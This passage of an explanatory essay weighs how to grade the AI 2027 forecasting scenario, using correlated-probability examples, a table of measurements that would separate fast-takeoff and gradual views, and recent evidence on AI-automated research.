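The best defense of the scenario is that readers can grade its predictions separately. They can mark the revenue figure as early, the valuation as slightly late and the merger of China's AI projects as wrong. Any long scenario, however good, would be judged false if the whole plot had to get a single true-or-false verdict.

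The details also tend to be right or wrong together, so all of them being right is more likely than multiplying their chances suggests. In the earlier example, ten details with an 80% chance each have an 11% chance of all being right if they are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that AI is moving fast, and that each detail has a 95% chance of being right if it is and a 70% chance if it isn't. Each detail still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are right rises to 26%.

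Shared causes also let early results support later ones. In this example, if the first five details come true, the chance that AI is moving fast rises from 40% to 75%, and the chance that the sixth comes true rises from 80% to 89%. If the details were independent, the sixth would stay at 80%. Chip production in 2026 shares most of its causes with chip production in 2027, so an accurate forecast for one year supports the forecast for the other. It shares almost no causes with the goals that AIs adopt, so accuracy about chips gives little support to AI 2027's account of those goals, to which Lifland gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

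### Numbers that separate the views

Asterisk's joint article and Narayanan's later comments make it possible to sort the figures by how much they would tell the two sides apart.

| Measurement | What the two sides expect | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | AI 2027's forecast for 2025 and 2026 extends past growth, and gradual change is compatible with it | Hardly |
| Benchmark scores | Both think AI could beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | No |
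| Errands such as booking a flight | Neither would be very surprised if AI still failed at them at the end of 2029 | No |
| Revenue | Both expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, but they disagree about how fast businesses will adopt it | A little |
| Speed of AI research after AI does nearly all of it | AI 2027's authors expect dramatic acceleration; Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck | Yes |
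| Expert ability in fields with slow feedback | AI 2027's authors expect it soon after automated research; Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the AI | Yes |

Revenue is the hardest to classify. Lifland saw its growth as evidence that businesses are adopting AI quickly, which counts against predictions of slow adoption. Newman thought the same figures were extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for AIs as capable as their test scores imply. Under either interpretation, revenue is weak evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development.

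Suppose the invented reader from earlier sees a measurement that separates the views, one that is four times as likely if the explosive view is right as it is under either of the others. The reader's probability for the explosive view would rise from 37% to 70%, a much larger change than all the on-schedule results of 2026 produced.

Even a useful number can support opposite conclusions. Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research AI has automated. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and got a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Narayanan, writing in September 2026, saw no sign in such a chart that an intelligence explosion was near. He pointed to the many software teams that now let AI write almost all of their code but still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects the same in research even if AI does 100% of the tasks, because people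 will still do whatever work between tasks can't be specified well enough to hand over. The percentage therefore can't settle the dispute, but the speed at which models improve once it is near 100 could.

METR (2025) had described the same problem a year earlier. Measurements of AI's research ability were improving, but people disagreed about what they implied. The two camps agreed on at least one result that would count as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They define strong AGI roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

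The article has no equally clear test for the other side, but one follows from it. AI 2027 treats RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research. If AIs far surpass experts on such tests for years and research hardly speeds up, that would count against reading benchmarks this way.

The two sides agree on less than they did when they wrote the article. In 2025 they all thought that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that until it did, automating parts of AI research would speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so". METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is evidence against that second claim, so it should surprise both sides. By November 2026, the AI 2027 team thought Top-Expert-Dominating AI was about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. The two sides now disagree about the next 13 months, which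 they did not in 2025, even though they were looking for disagreements.

The article also predicted that in early 2029 AIs still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams called possibly the most important advance in mathematics in a century. A person guided the work, so the two sides could disagree about whether the discovery was independent. The proof is strong evidence of ability outside software engineering, but weaker evidence against the bottleneck Tadepalli described, because a computer can check each step of a proof immediately. Comparable success in medicine or management would be more direct evidence against that bottleneck, because the results of decisions in those fields can take years to appear.
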